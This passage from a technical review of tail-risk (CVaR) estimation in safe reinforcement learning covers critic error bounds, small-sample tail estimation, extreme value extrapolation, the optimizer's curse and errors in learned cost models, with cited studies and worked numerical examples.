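The guarantee of 57 is more than twice the intended limit of 25. To guarantee 25, a designer would have to lower the limit on estimated CVaR by δ/√α, which is 31.6 in this example and would make the limit negative. At α = 0.1, the lowered limit stays positive only if δ is below 7.9, and at α = 0.01 only if δ is below 2.5.

Calculating δ requires the true distribution of costs, which is what the critic is supposed to estimate. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this and use the original limit without a safety margin. They argue that δ stays small because the critic's training loss quickly falls to a low level.

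A low training loss is weak evidence of a small δ, because the critic's training target includes its own prediction for the next state. Suppose every prediction is 0.1 lower than its target. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Keswani and colleagues use, these gaps add up over a long episode to an error of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, the value of δ in the example. If costs are predictable, the training loss is only about 0.0025. The loss also averages over stored experience, so rare states have little influence on it, whereas the theorem requires a separate δ for each state and action.

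The guarantee also holds only for a fixed policy. Training keeps changing the policy, and searching for high return under a cost limit favours policies whose tail costs the critic underestimates. A δ measured earlier can therefore be too small for the final policy.

The experiments with *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* do not show how large these errors are in an extreme tail. The main tests used α = 0.5, which gives tail outcomes only twice their usual weight, and reported mean cost instead of CVaR. On ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, the algorithm's mean cost was always within the limit and was the lowest or tied for the lowest on seven. In a separate comparison, lowering α from 1 to as little as 0.2 reduced average cost during training while returns stayed competitive. This suggests that a learned tail estimate can be useful at moderate values of α. In a driving simulator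 with a much stricter limit of 0.1, every algorithm's average cost remained above the limit.

Because the algorithm updates λ from the costs of real episodes, λ keeps rising while those costs are too high, even if the critic underestimates the tail. An earlier algorithm, WCSAC, updates λ from the critic's estimate instead. WCSAC had a mean cost of 29.1 on the Walker2d task, against 5.1 for the newer algorithm, but on three of the four navigation tasks it had a lower cost and also a lower return. The algorithms also differ in their reward critics, so these results cannot isolate the effect of the λ update.

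A higher λ also helps only if the critic predicts higher costs for dangerous actions. If it predicts no cost for the action that leads to a disaster, the penalty on that action is zero at any λ.

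## Estimating a tail from few samples

An estimate of CVaR can be far off even when every recorded cost is correct, because few episodes fall in the tail. At α = 0.01, 1,000 episodes contain only ten tail observations.

### The sample estimate and its variance

The usual estimate takes Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula and replaces the expected value with an average over the n recorded costs C₁, …, Cₙ:

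estimated CVaR = the minimum over t of { t + (1/(nα)) · Σ max(Cᵢ − t, 0) }

If nα is a whole number, this is the average of the nα highest costs. In large samples, its variance is approximately:

[Var(C | tail) + (1 − α) · (CVaR − VaR)²] / (nα)

Here Var(C | tail) is the variance of costs within the tail. The expression in t is almost flat near its minimum, so a small error in locating VaR hardly changes the estimate. The estimate's variance is therefore close to that of the average of max(C − VaR, 0)/α, which gives the formula. The formula's first term reflects the spread of costs within the tail, and the second arises because the number of episodes above VaR varies from sample to sample.

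The denominator nα is the expected number of tail observations, so keeping it constant as α falls from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many episodes. The table gives results for 1,000 episodes whose costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 10, which has a fairly thin tail.

| α | Tail observations | True CVaR | Average estimate | Standard error (formula) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.3 |
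| 0.1 | 100 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 56.1 | 55.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 79.1 | 74.9 | 14.1 |

The standard error is about 4% of the true value at α = 0.1, not much worse than the 3% for the mean, but it rises to 18% at α = 0.001.

### Why the estimate is too low on average

The average estimates in the table are at or below the true values, and this holds for any cost distribution. For a fixed t, the sample expression equals the true one on average. At t = VaR, that average is the true CVaR. But the estimate uses whichever t gives the lowest value in the sample, which can only be equal to or lower than the value at VaR. Its average therefore cannot exceed the true CVaR. (Noisy scores push the estimate the other way.)

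In the table, the bias is small compared with the standard error. It is larger when a single rare disaster accounts for all the cost. Suppose each episode under a policy has a 0.1% chance of a disaster with a cost of 1,000, and no cost otherwise. The policy's CVaR at α = 0.001 is then 1,000. A sample of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no disaster, which makes the estimate 0. Otherwise the estimate is 1,000, so the average estimate is about 632.

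A sample without disasters is also weak evidence of safety. Even if disasters happened three times as often, about 5% of samples of this size would contain none. Estimating the mean doesn't help, since that estimate is also 0 when the sample contains no disasters.

### How fast any algorithm can learn

Could a cleverer algorithm get around the shortage of tail data? Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, proved that there is a limit. In their setting, a learner picks one of A actions in each of K episodes and receives a return between 0 and 1. The tail consists of the lowest returns, so a higher CVaR is better. Regret is the total, over all episodes, of the gap between the best available CVaR and the CVaR of the chosen action. For any algorithm and any α below 0.5, some problem makes the expected regret at least

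(1/(24e)) · √((A − 1)K/α)

once K is large enough. Here e is about 2.718.

The proof uses pairs of actions that are hard to tell apart but have very different CVaRs. Suppose each action returns 0 when it fails and 1 when it succeeds, and one fails in 1% of episodes and the other in 0.9%. At α = 0.01, the first action's CVaR is 0 because the worst 1% of its returns are all 0. The second action's CVaR is 0.1 because a tenth of its worst 1% are successes. In 10,000 episodes each, the actions fail about 100 and 90 times, with a standard deviation of about 10, so even that many episodes give only weak evidence of which action fails more often. About 100 episodes each would give similar evidence about which of two actions has the higher mean return if their means differ by 0.1.

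Average regret per episode over K episodes shrinks in proportion to 1/√(αK). Reducing α from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes 100 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret, the same factor as for the sampling variance.

For single-action problems, Wang and colleagues also gave an algorithm whose regret matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. For sequential problems with S states, the lower bound becomes proportional to √(SAK/α). They proved that their algorithm CVaR-UCBVI reaches that rate if returns vary continuously and their probability density never falls too low. This condition fails if, for example, the return depends only on whether a robot crashes. Without the condition, their bound grows as 1/α instead of 1/√α.

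Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, proves that CVaR-UCBVI achieves near-minimax leading-order regret without a continuity assumption. The main step bounds the variance of the shortfall of returns below the algorithm's chosen threshold by α plus a term for estimation error. The standard deviation is therefore at most about √α, and the CVaR formula divides this by α, which gives 1/√α.

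Other terms in Chen's bound still grow as 1/α. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they dominate until the number of episodes K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α, where H is the number of steps per episode. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.01, that takes 160 billion episodes. The algorithm may do much better than its proven bound, but the theory doesn't guarantee the faster rate at realistic sample sizes. Both papers also assume finitely many states and known reward distributions, so their limits reflect only sampling error, not errors in a learned cost model.

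### Extrapolating beyond the data

Extreme value theory offers a way to get more from a small sample, by using moderately bad outcomes to estimate worse ones. It relies on a theorem about excesses, the amounts by which costs exceed a threshold u. For most common continuous distributions, as u rises, the excesses come to follow a generalized Pareto distribution. In this distribution, the probability that an excess is larger than y is

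(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ determines how slowly the tail thins. If ξ is negative, costs have a maximum. At zero, the formula becomes the exponential distribution, and positive values give heavier tails. The variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more. When ξ is 1 or more, the mean is also infinite and CVaR does not exist.

The procedure, known as peaks over threshold, has five steps:

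1. Choose a threshold u below VaR, and record the share p of costs above it.
2. Subtract u from each of those costs to get the excesses.
3. Fit ξ and σ to the excesses, by maximum likelihood or by matching their mean and variance.
4. Compute VaR = u + (σ/ξ) · [(p/α)^ξ − 1].
5. Compute CVaR = VaR + (σ + ξ · (VaR − u))/(1 − ξ).

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 costs exceed u = 10, so p = 0.05, and that a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the excesses has a scale of 2. At α = 0.001, a shape of 0.1 gives a VaR of 19.6 and a CVaR of about 23. A shape of 0.5 gives a VaR of 34.3 and a CVaR of about 63, and a shape of 0.9 gives a CVaR of about 760.

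The fit uses 50 observations where the sample average uses one, but 50 are too few to estimate the shape ξ precisely. The standard error of its maximum-likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√50, or 0.18 when the true shape is 0.3, so shapes of 0.1 and 0.5 are each only about one standard error away. Extrapolation replaces chance variation in a single worst episode with uncertainty about the shape, which helps only if there are enough excesses and the generalized Pareto form fits them.

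### Tests with known costs

In *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, Troop, Godin and Yu (2019) compared extrapolation with the sample average on artificial costs whose true CVaR they could calculate. They drew 5,000 costs in each of 1,000 runs and updated both estimates after every cost, with α = 0.001. The costs came from generalized Pareto, lognormal or Weibull distributions, of which only the first has an exactly generalized Pareto tail.

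For most settings, extrapolation had larger errors than the sample average early in the run and smaller ones later. It became more accurate in most runs before its root-mean-square error fell below that of the sample average. This suggests that it was usually closer but occasionally very wrong, probably because a fitted shape parameter near 1 makes the estimate extremely large. To limit this, the researchers discarded any threshold that gave a shape parameter above 0.9.

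In another experiment, a learner chose repeatedly among five actions with different cost distributions. The first 1,000 choices were random, and afterwards the learner usually picked the action with the lowest estimated CVaR. Again, the learner found the safest action more often with the sample average at first, and more often with extrapolation later. After the random phase, each action had only about 200 recorded costs, with an average of 0.2 tail observations among them.

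In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024), Davar, Godin and Garrido used extrapolation to train policies. In their first test, the policy was a single number that set the scale of a generalized Pareto cost distribution. At each of 500 steps, the algorithm drew 2,000 costs and adjusted the number to lower the estimated CVaR at α = 0.002. At that level, the sample average uses only four of the 2,000 costs. Over 50 runs at each of three shape parameters (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), extrapolation approached the best policy faster than the sample average, and its advantage grew as the shape parameter increased.

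The variance formula explains why the sample average performed poorly. At a shape of 0.4, the best policy has a true CVaR of about 95, and the formula gives a standard error of about 49. At the other two shapes, the variance is infinite. But the test also favoured extrapolation, since the costs had exactly the distribution that extrapolation assumes.

Their second, more realistic test involved a bank that has sold a stock option. The bank must pay out if the stock price rises far enough, and it can offset part of this risk by buying other options, which are expensive. The policy chose what share to offset, with α = 0.001. Davar and colleagues estimated the best share at about 0.60, using a million simulated price paths per candidate. Over 100 runs, extrapolation came closer to this share than the sample average did, and its advantage was larger with 1,000 paths per step than with 10,000.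 Neither method converged to the best share, which the researchers attribute to the bias of both estimates in finite samples.

This algorithm changes one policy parameter at a time to see how the estimate responds, which is impractical for a neural network. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) computed the effect of all parameters at once by differentiating through the fitted tail. They trained two otherwise identical networks to hedge an option on a stock with occasional large jumps, again at α = 0.001. One network used the sample average and the other used extrapolation. Extrapolation reduced CVaR faster over roughly the first 15 passes through the training data and varied less among four runs. After about 20 passes, the two methods had similar CVaRs.

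The researchers then tested the policies on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 extreme ones, where the option's payout was in the top 0.1%.

| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, sample average | Ordinary paths, extrapolation | Extreme paths, sample average | Extreme paths, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
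| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

Extrapolation cut the mean loss on extreme paths by 43%. Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that this does not mean that overall risk fell by 43%. The extreme paths are those with the largest payouts, but a policy may lose more on other paths. The two methods also had similar CVaRs in validation.

Scarce data may not fully explain the difference either. Extrapolation kept its advantage on extreme paths at every training-set size tested, from 50,000 to 400,000 paths. The sample average had between 50 and 400 tail observations in these tests, and if scarcity were the full explanation, one would expect the advantage to shrink as that number grew.

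### Extrapolating a critic's predictions

The hedging tests fitted the tail to simulated losses. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead fitted it to the output of a distributional critic. Their algorithm, EVAC, keeps the critic's quantiles for the best 96% of outcomes and replaces the worst 4% with a generalized Pareto tail. The policy then minimizes CVaR at α = 0.05.

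They tested it on simulated robots that sometimes receive a large penalty for entering a risky region, for example by running too fast or crossing a hazard. The three baselines also used distributional critics, but without a fitted tail. The table shows the share of time the robots spent in the risky region, averaged over five trained agents per algorithm.

| Task | Chance of penalty per risky step | EVAC | Range of the three baselines |
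|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 2.9% | 16.6–41.3% |
| Hopper | 5% | 3.7% | 11.1–56.2% |
| Walker2d | 5% | 3.0% | 14.8–20.2% |
| Navigation, one large hazard | 5% | 0.0% | 10.9–18.3% |
| Navigation, several small hazards | 3% | 2.6% | 12.9–22.3% |

EVAC spent less time in the risky region on every task, but it also had the lowest reward of the four algorithms on Hopper and Walker2d. The penalties are rare only per step, because a HalfCheetah robot that ran too fast for a full episode of 1,000 steps would receive about 50 of them. These results therefore provide little evidence about disasters that occur once in thousands of episodes.

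It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from a more accurate tail. EVAC fits its tail to the critic's own predictions, so the fit cannot add information about disasters the critic has not learned. EVAC's critic predicted returns much more accurately than the baselines' critics did, but each critic predicted the returns of its own policy, and returns are easier to predict when the policy avoids random penalties.

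Somavaji NS and colleagues also argue mathematically that fitting the tail reduces the variance of extreme quantile estimates. But they treat the threshold as known, and they compare a fit to samples from the tail alone with an estimate from the same number of samples from the whole distribution. When the tail is 4% of outcomes, the fitted tail therefore uses 25 times as many tail observations.

### When extrapolation fails

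A badly chosen threshold can undo the benefit. If u is too low, the excesses include ordinary costs that do not follow a generalized Pareto distribution, and if it is too high, too few excesses remain to estimate the shape. When EVAC's fitted tail covered the worst 10% of outcomes instead of the worst 4%, the share of risky steps on HalfCheetah rose from 2.9% to 35.2%, yet the reported CVaR of return (higher is better) improved from 157 to 184. This CVaR is defined by the critic's quantiles, and the critic's estimate did not reflect the increase in risky steps.

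The studies with known costs choose the threshold u automatically, by testing how well a generalized Pareto distribution fits the excesses above each of 20 to 50 candidates. With few excesses, the test often misses a poor fit, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin note that passing it does not prove that the tail is generalized Pareto. Both option-hedging studies fit the distribution by matching the mean and variance of the excesses, which always gives a shape estimate below 0.5, however heavy the true tail is.

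Training also makes the tail harder to estimate, because each change to the policy can change the tail. Davar and colleagues drew new costs at every step, about two million per run in their first test, which is practical only in a simulator. Reusing older episodes requires less new data, but the fitted tail then partly describes earlier policies. For example, if a robot has just learned a shortcut along a ledge, its earlier scrapes against walls are a poor guide to the cost of a fall.

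The same problem arises with a fixed policy if catastrophes have a different cause from ordinary losses. Suppose the costs in the worked example (shape 0.1) come from a warehouse robot's minor collisions, and its battery also catches fire in one episode out of 2,000, at a cost of 10,000. The true CVaR at α = 0.001 is about 5,000, because fires make up half of the tail. But 61% of samples of 1,000 episodes contain no fire, and extrapolating from the collisions in those samples gives about 23. The sample average also misses the fires, but extrapolation can be more misleading because it gives a figure for events worse than any in the data and may fit the collisions very well.

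Extrapolation also depends on correct costs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores exceed 10, and their excesses have the mean and variance of an exponential distribution with scale 2. The extrapolated CVaR at α = 0.001 is then about 20. If a faulty cost model gives one of these outcomes a score of 100, matching the mean and variance raises the shape from 0 to about 0.45 and CVaR to about 54. This is still less than the sample average, which would be 100. Extrapolation cannot correct for a disaster that the model scores as ordinary, because its score is not among the excesses. And if the model's output is capped at 1, as an estimated probability of harm is, even the most severe outcome cannot score higher.

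## What happens when an estimated tail measure is optimized

Designers usually estimate CVaR to choose a policy. Choosing the one with the lowest estimate adds another error, because the estimate tends to understate that policy's risk. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose that 100 policies all have a true CVaR of 25, and that their estimates are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard error of 5. The lowest estimate averages about 12.5, which is 2.5 standard errors too low, so a designer who chooses that policy would expect half its true risk. With 10 policies the lowest estimate averages 17.3, and with 1,000 it averages 8.8, so the underestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is smaller when the estimates share part of their error, because a shared error doesn't affect which policy looks best.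 If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the lowest of 100 estimates averages 18.7.

A smaller α makes the problem worse by raising the standard error. The table gives results for 100 policies with 1,000 episodes each, where all costs follow an exponential distribution with mean 10.

| α | True CVaR of every policy | Lowest of 100 estimates, on average | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8% |
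| 0.1 | 33.0 | 29.7 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 56.1 | 46 | 18% |
| 0.001 | 79.1 | 53 | 33% |

Mulumudi and colleagues bound how far the chosen option's true CVaR can exceed that of the best option. For m options, n observations and losses with finite variance, the bound is proportional to (1/α) · √(log(4m/δ)/n), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. At δ = 0.05, going from 100 options to 10,000 raises the bound by 23%, while lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises it tenfold.

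Selection still helps if the policies really differ and their estimates are equally noisy. If the true CVaRs in the first example vary around 25 with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest estimate averages 7.3 and the chosen policy's true CVaR averages 16.1. The chosen policy is worse than its estimate on average, but half of the apparent improvement is real.

Picking the policy with the lowest estimated CVaR can be worse than picking at random when the more dangerous policies have noisier estimates. This is common because a wide spread of costs in the tail raises the standard error. Suppose 50 policies have a CVaR of 25 and a standard error of 2, and another 50 have a CVaR of 30 and a standard error of 10. The lowest estimate averages 20.5 in the first group and 7.5 in the second, so the designer almost always picks a policy with a CVaR of 30, while a random pick would average 27.5.

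Rare disasters are an extreme case. If 100 policies each have a 0.1% chance of a disaster per episode and each is run for 1,000 episodes, about 37 of them will show no disasters. Their estimated CVaR will be 0, so they will all look better than a policy with a harmless cost of 5 in every episode.

The curse can also be too small to cancel CVaR's advantage over the mean. Suppose 50 policies cost 100 in a tenth of their episodes and nothing otherwise, while another policy always costs 12. The 50 dangerous policies have a mean cost of only 10, so minimising the mean selects one of them. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the lowest of their 50 estimated CVaRs at α = 0.1 is still around 79, so minimising estimated CVaR selects the policy that always costs 12.

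Optimization can select for errors in learned models in the same way. A policy can converge to actions whose cost its critic underestimates, and a planner can find action sequences that are safe only in its dynamics model.

### Evidence from portfolio selection

Finance has the most developed theory of what happens when someone minimizes an estimated CVaR. An investor divides money among assets to minimize the CVaR of losses, estimated from past returns, then holds that portfolio.

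Minimizing an estimated CVaR can give poor results even under ideal conditions. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (El Karoui, Lim and Vahn, 2018) simulated daily returns for 10 stocks from a normal distribution with a fixed mean and covariance, in a setup modelled on Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn (2011). Each simulated investor saw 250 days of returns and minimized CVaR at α = 0.05, which left 12.5 observations in the tail. Among the chosen portfolios with a true daily return of 0.1%, the true CVaR ranged from 1.3% to 4%. Real investors would face heavier tails and distributions that change over time.

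In some samples, no portfolio minimizes the estimated risk. Suppose asset A returned 2% on Monday and −1% on Tuesday, and asset B returned 1% and −3%. An investor who puts $100 in A loses $1 on the worse day. But the investor can also sell borrowed units of B (short selling) and put the proceeds in A. With $200 in A and $100 short in B, the investor gains $1 on the worse day, and with $1,000 in A and $900 short in B, the gain is $11. Increasing both positions by the same amount always lowers the estimated risk further.

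Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that this happens with every coherent risk measure, including CVaR. If asset A beats asset B in every period of the sample, then holding A and shorting an equal amount of B gains money in every period, so the position's estimated risk is negative. Under a coherent measure, the risk of a sum is at most the sum of the risks, so adding this position to any portfolio lowers its estimated risk, and no portfolio can have the lowest. The same argument applies to combinations of assets, and one combination can beat another in every period of a sample by chance, even if no asset is better in the long run. Kondor (2014), in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, calls the result a false arbitrage alert, meaning that the data appear to offer a profit without risk.

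When the risk measure is the single worst loss in the sample, which is CVaR at its smallest usable α, Kondor and Varga-Haszonits give the exact probability that an optimum exists. With N assets and T periods, it equals the probability that T − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at least N − 1 heads. For 10 assets, that is 21% with 15 periods, 68% with 20 and 99.99% with 40. For large portfolios, an optimum almost always exists if T is more than twice N and almost never if it is less. This threshold is nearly the same at α = 0.05 and α = 0.01. At much larger α, investors need more periods per asset, because the average of many of the worst losses is easier to push below zero than the single worst loss.

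A good optimum requires far more data than is needed for an optimum to exist. El Karoui and colleagues' investors had 25 observations per stock. When returns are normal, an investor who minimizes variance ends up with a standard deviation about 1/√(1 − N/T) times the lowest attainable one, where N is the number of assets and T is the number of observations. Keeping the excess to 5% takes about 11 observations per asset. With CVaR, the error is larger for the same data, and it becomes infinite when the data fall to about two observations per asset, compared with one for variance.

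Assuming the correct distribution reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *The instability of downside risk measures*, Varga-Haszonits and Kondor (2008) considered an investor who knows that returns are normal and only has to estimate their means and covariances. For both VaR and CVaR, some samples still had no optimum. An optimizer can likewise exploit errors in the parameters of a tail fitted with extreme value theory.

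Most policies have no equivalent of an unlimited short position. For example, a robot cannot take a route a negative number of times, and if costs are never negative, the estimated CVaR cannot fall below 0. The requirement of two observations per asset therefore can't be used to work out how many episodes a policy needs. The number of weights in a neural network also can't simply be substituted for N, because the weights don't act independently.

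The instability does carry over. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits point out that if short selling is banned, the investor puts as much as the rules allow into whichever asset dominates the sample, and a different asset may dominate the next sample. A delivery robot with two equally risky routes could likewise learn from one batch of episodes to always take the left route, and from another to always take the right.

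Unlike an investor, who has a single fixed history, a reinforcement learning policy that trains in a simulator keeps producing new episodes. If the policy moves toward an action that only looked safe, those episodes can reveal the danger. Training on a fixed dataset lacks this correction.

### Outliers in CVaR training

Training a classifier on CVaR also selects mislabelled examples, because they tend to be among those with the highest loss. This is probably why wrong labels did so much damage in the experiments by Zhai and colleagues.

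A choice based on CVaR can depend on a single observation even if every label is correct. Mulumudi and colleagues use data with infinite variance to construct two options, one with a strictly lower true CVaR. They prove that adding or removing one of n observations changes which option looks better with probability at least about n^(1−p), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The parameter p lies between 1 and 2, and a lower p means a heavier tail. At p = 1.5, a sample 100 times as large makes this lower bound only 10 times smaller. The example is a worst case in which the losses depend on the sample size, so it does not predict how often one observation would reverse the ranking of two given policies.

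### CVaR weighting in a network-defence simulation

In a recent reinforcement learning experiment, CVaR training appears to have made the worst outcomes worse. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) compared ways to train five agents that defend a simulated company network against a scripted attacker. One method ranked the episodes in each training batch by return and learned only from the worst tenth, or from the single worst episode if the batch was small. Its rate of catastrophic episodes was 0.090, compared with 0.015 for a baseline that weighted all episodes equally. Its average return over the worst tenth of episodes was also lower, at −6,509 compared with −6,226.

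Silva attributes this to a training run too short to contain the variety of episodes that CVaR weighting needs, rather than to outliers. His other results fit this explanation well. The CVaR-weighted agents seem to have learned very little. Their mean return was −5,131, compared with −5,149 for agents that acted at random and −3,937 for the baseline. In batches of eight episodes, the size Silva uses for a related method, CVaR weighting would train the agent on only one episode per batch.

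The comparison is too weak to support a general conclusion. Each rate comes from a single training run. The CVaR-weighted agents had 9 catastrophes in 100 episodes, and the baseline had 3 in 200. Four other methods without CVaR weighting, also with one run of 100 episodes each, had rates between 0 and 0.12.

The definition of a catastrophe is also doubtful. Silva counts an episode as catastrophic if its average alert level exceeds 8, taking this as a sign that the attacker has compromised many machines. Agents that did nothing had no catastrophic episodes by this measure, although their mean return of −6,792 was worse than that of random agents. The experiment is therefore better evidence that tail weighting slows learning than that it causes more catastrophes. It also provides little evidence about errors in a learned reward or cost model, because the simulator supplied the rewards.

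### Regularization

The usual remedy in portfolio selection is regularization, which restricts the choice of portfolio so that it depends less on chance features of the sample. Kondor supported regulators' plan to replace VaR with expected shortfall, but wanted them to also require banks to regularize. The KL-divergence penalty in language-model training has a similar purpose, since it keeps the policy close to responses on which the reward model has data.

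El Karoui and colleagues regularize by limiting the uncertainty of the estimates. Their investor minimizes estimated CVaR, but only among portfolios whose estimated mean and estimated CVaR have sample variances below chosen limits. In simulations with three models of stock returns, the resulting portfolios were closer on average to the best attainable combinations of risk and return, and varied less between samples. The limits can keep the investor from reaching the true optimum even with unlimited data, but the researchers accept this because real samples are small.

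A simple version of this idea, adding two standard errors to each estimate, would fix the example of the 50 safer and 50 more dangerous policies. The lowest total would average 24.5 among the safer policies and 27.5 among the more dangerous ones, so the designer would usually choose a safer one. But this works only if the standard errors are reliable. If a policy's disasters are missing from the sample, its estimated CVaR and standard error are both 0, and no penalty based on the sample's variance will exclude it.

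El Karoui and colleagues also propose replacing CVaR with variance when returns follow an elliptical distribution, such as the normal or Student's t. For such returns, CVaR is a weighted sum of the mean loss and the standard deviation. Among portfolios with the same expected return, the one with the lowest variance therefore has the lowest CVaR, and the investor can estimate variance from all 250 days instead of the worst 12 or 13. Like extrapolation, the substitution fails if disasters have a different cause from everyday costs.

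### Trimming and capping suspected outliers

Designers can also discard the highest losses, as DORO does, at the risk of losing real disasters along with wrong labels.

Capping is gentler. For losses with finite variance, one of Mulumudi and colleagues' estimators caps each loss at √(Mn), where M is an upper bound on the mean squared loss and n is the number of observations. With M = 100 and 1,000 observations, the cap is about 316. A real disaster with a loss of 1,000 would stay in the tail but count for less than a third of that loss. With 10,000 observations, the cap rises to 1,000 and the disaster counts in full. The same cap applies to a false score of 1,000, so capping limits the damage from errors without identifying them.

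A designer can find out how much the optimizer's curse has distorted an estimate by running the chosen policy for new episodes and estimating its CVaR again. The new estimate is free of the selection effect because those episodes played no part in the choice. In the example with 100 equal policies, it would average 25 instead of 12.5. But if a learned cost model also scores the new episodes, and the policy was chosen because that model assigns an ordinary cost to one kind of disaster, the second estimate will be as wrong as the first.

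## False and missed catastrophes in learned cost estimates

A false catastrophe is a harmless outcome with an extreme estimated cost, such as driving over a shadow that a car's cost model scores like a pedestrian. A missed catastrophe is a disaster with an ordinary estimated cost. False catastrophes have some of the highest scores, so they enter the estimated tail, and the policy learns to avoid the harmless states that lead to them. Missed catastrophes stay out of the tail when α is small, and when α is large they contribute only their ordinary scores. Lowering α therefore makes a policy more cautious about outcomes with high estimated costs but adds no protection against missed catastrophes.

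### Base rates

When disasters are rare, even an accurate model flags mostly false catastrophes. Suppose 1 outcome in 10,000 is a disaster with a cost of 1,000, and every other outcome costs 20. The model scores 99% of disasters and 0.1% of harmless outcomes at 1,000, and everything else at 20. In a million outcomes, it detects 99 disasters, misses one and flags about 1,000 harmless outcomes, so about 91% of the flagged outcomes are false catastrophes.

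Flagged outcomes make up slightly more than 0.1% of the total, so they fill the whole tail at α = 0.001. The estimated CVaR is therefore 1,000, while the true CVaR is 118 because disasters make up only a tenth of the true tail. The error in the mean is much smaller, with an estimate of 21.1 and a true value of 20.1.

Even if the policy prevented every real disaster, the estimated CVaR would stay at 1,000 because false catastrophes would still fill the tail. The policy can lower the estimate only by avoiding harmless states that the model flags as catastrophic. At α = 0.01, flagged outcomes fill about 11% of the tail, and preventing every disaster lowers the estimate from 128 to 118. A wider tail can therefore be a better guide when false catastrophes outnumber real ones.

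### Causes of each error

Human labels can produce false catastrophes when each label covers several states. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), an evaluator labels a whole segment of behaviour as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. The learned cost function can then classify a safe state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. For example, if the floor in front of a staircase appears in 30 segments that end in a fall and 20 that don't, the model may classify the floor as unsafe. According to the paper, such mistakes should become rarer with more data or shorter segments.

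Missed catastrophes can come from a learned dynamics model. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) studies safety filters, which override a robot's action if the model predicts the action will lead to failure. In one unfamiliar situation, the model predicted that the robot would jump from the edge of failure to a safe state. Predictions like this can keep a filter from overriding an unsafe action.

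### Avoidance and missing data

A policy that avoids a falsely predicted catastrophe collects no data to correct the prediction. If a critic wrongly predicts a crash in a corridor, the robot takes another route and never records a safe trip through it. If the critic instead fails to predict a real danger there, the robot uses the corridor and crashes, and the recorded cost raises the critic's estimate.

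*C-MCTS* (2023) describes this asymmetry in a planner that searches through possible action sequences. If the planner's safety critic overestimates the cost of an action, the planner drops that branch of the search. If the critic underestimates it, the resulting unsafe trajectories become training data for the critic's next version. The crashes happen in a simulator, so they do no damage.

Even a crash corrects the estimate only if something records its true cost. If a learned cost model gives the crash an ordinary cost, a person has to notice the mistake. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, so it lacks even this correction.

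Researchers who study human judgement call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. A bad first impression discourages further trials that could correct it, so it lasts longer than an equally misleading good one. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the effect occurs even if a bad impression makes later trials less frequent without stopping them.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) analyses a simple case in which a learner tries two options once each, then repeats the one that looked better. Suppose two routes both have an average cost of 10, and the costs of single trips are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. After one trip on each, the recorded cost is on average 12.3 for the worse-looking route and 7.7 for the better-looking one. A second trip on the better-looking route raises its mean recorded cost to 8.9 on average,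 but the other route's stays at 12.3.

Learning theorists study an extreme version of this problem called apple tasting. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner sees an item's true label only if it accepts the item. One remedy, used in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020), is to test some rejected items at random. This works well if accepting a bad item does little harm. But in the base-rate example, 9% of flagged outcomes are real disasters, so each random test would have a 9% chance of causing one.

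### Forgetting a danger

A network can also forget how to predict a real danger because the agent has learned to avoid it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues describe this cycle in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016). After a few catastrophes, an agent learns to avoid the states that lead to them. Its recent experience then contains fewer dangerous states, and training on it can overwrite what the network learned about them. The policy drifts back toward those states, and the agent suffers the catastrophe again.

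They demonstrated this with a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the highest. In their game Adventure Seeker, a player earns more reward higher up a hill but dies by going over the edge. The network quickly learned to stop in time, but with more training it began always moving uphill. They argue that a larger penalty for dying doesn't solve the problem, because the penalty stops affecting the network once the stored experience no longer includes any deaths.

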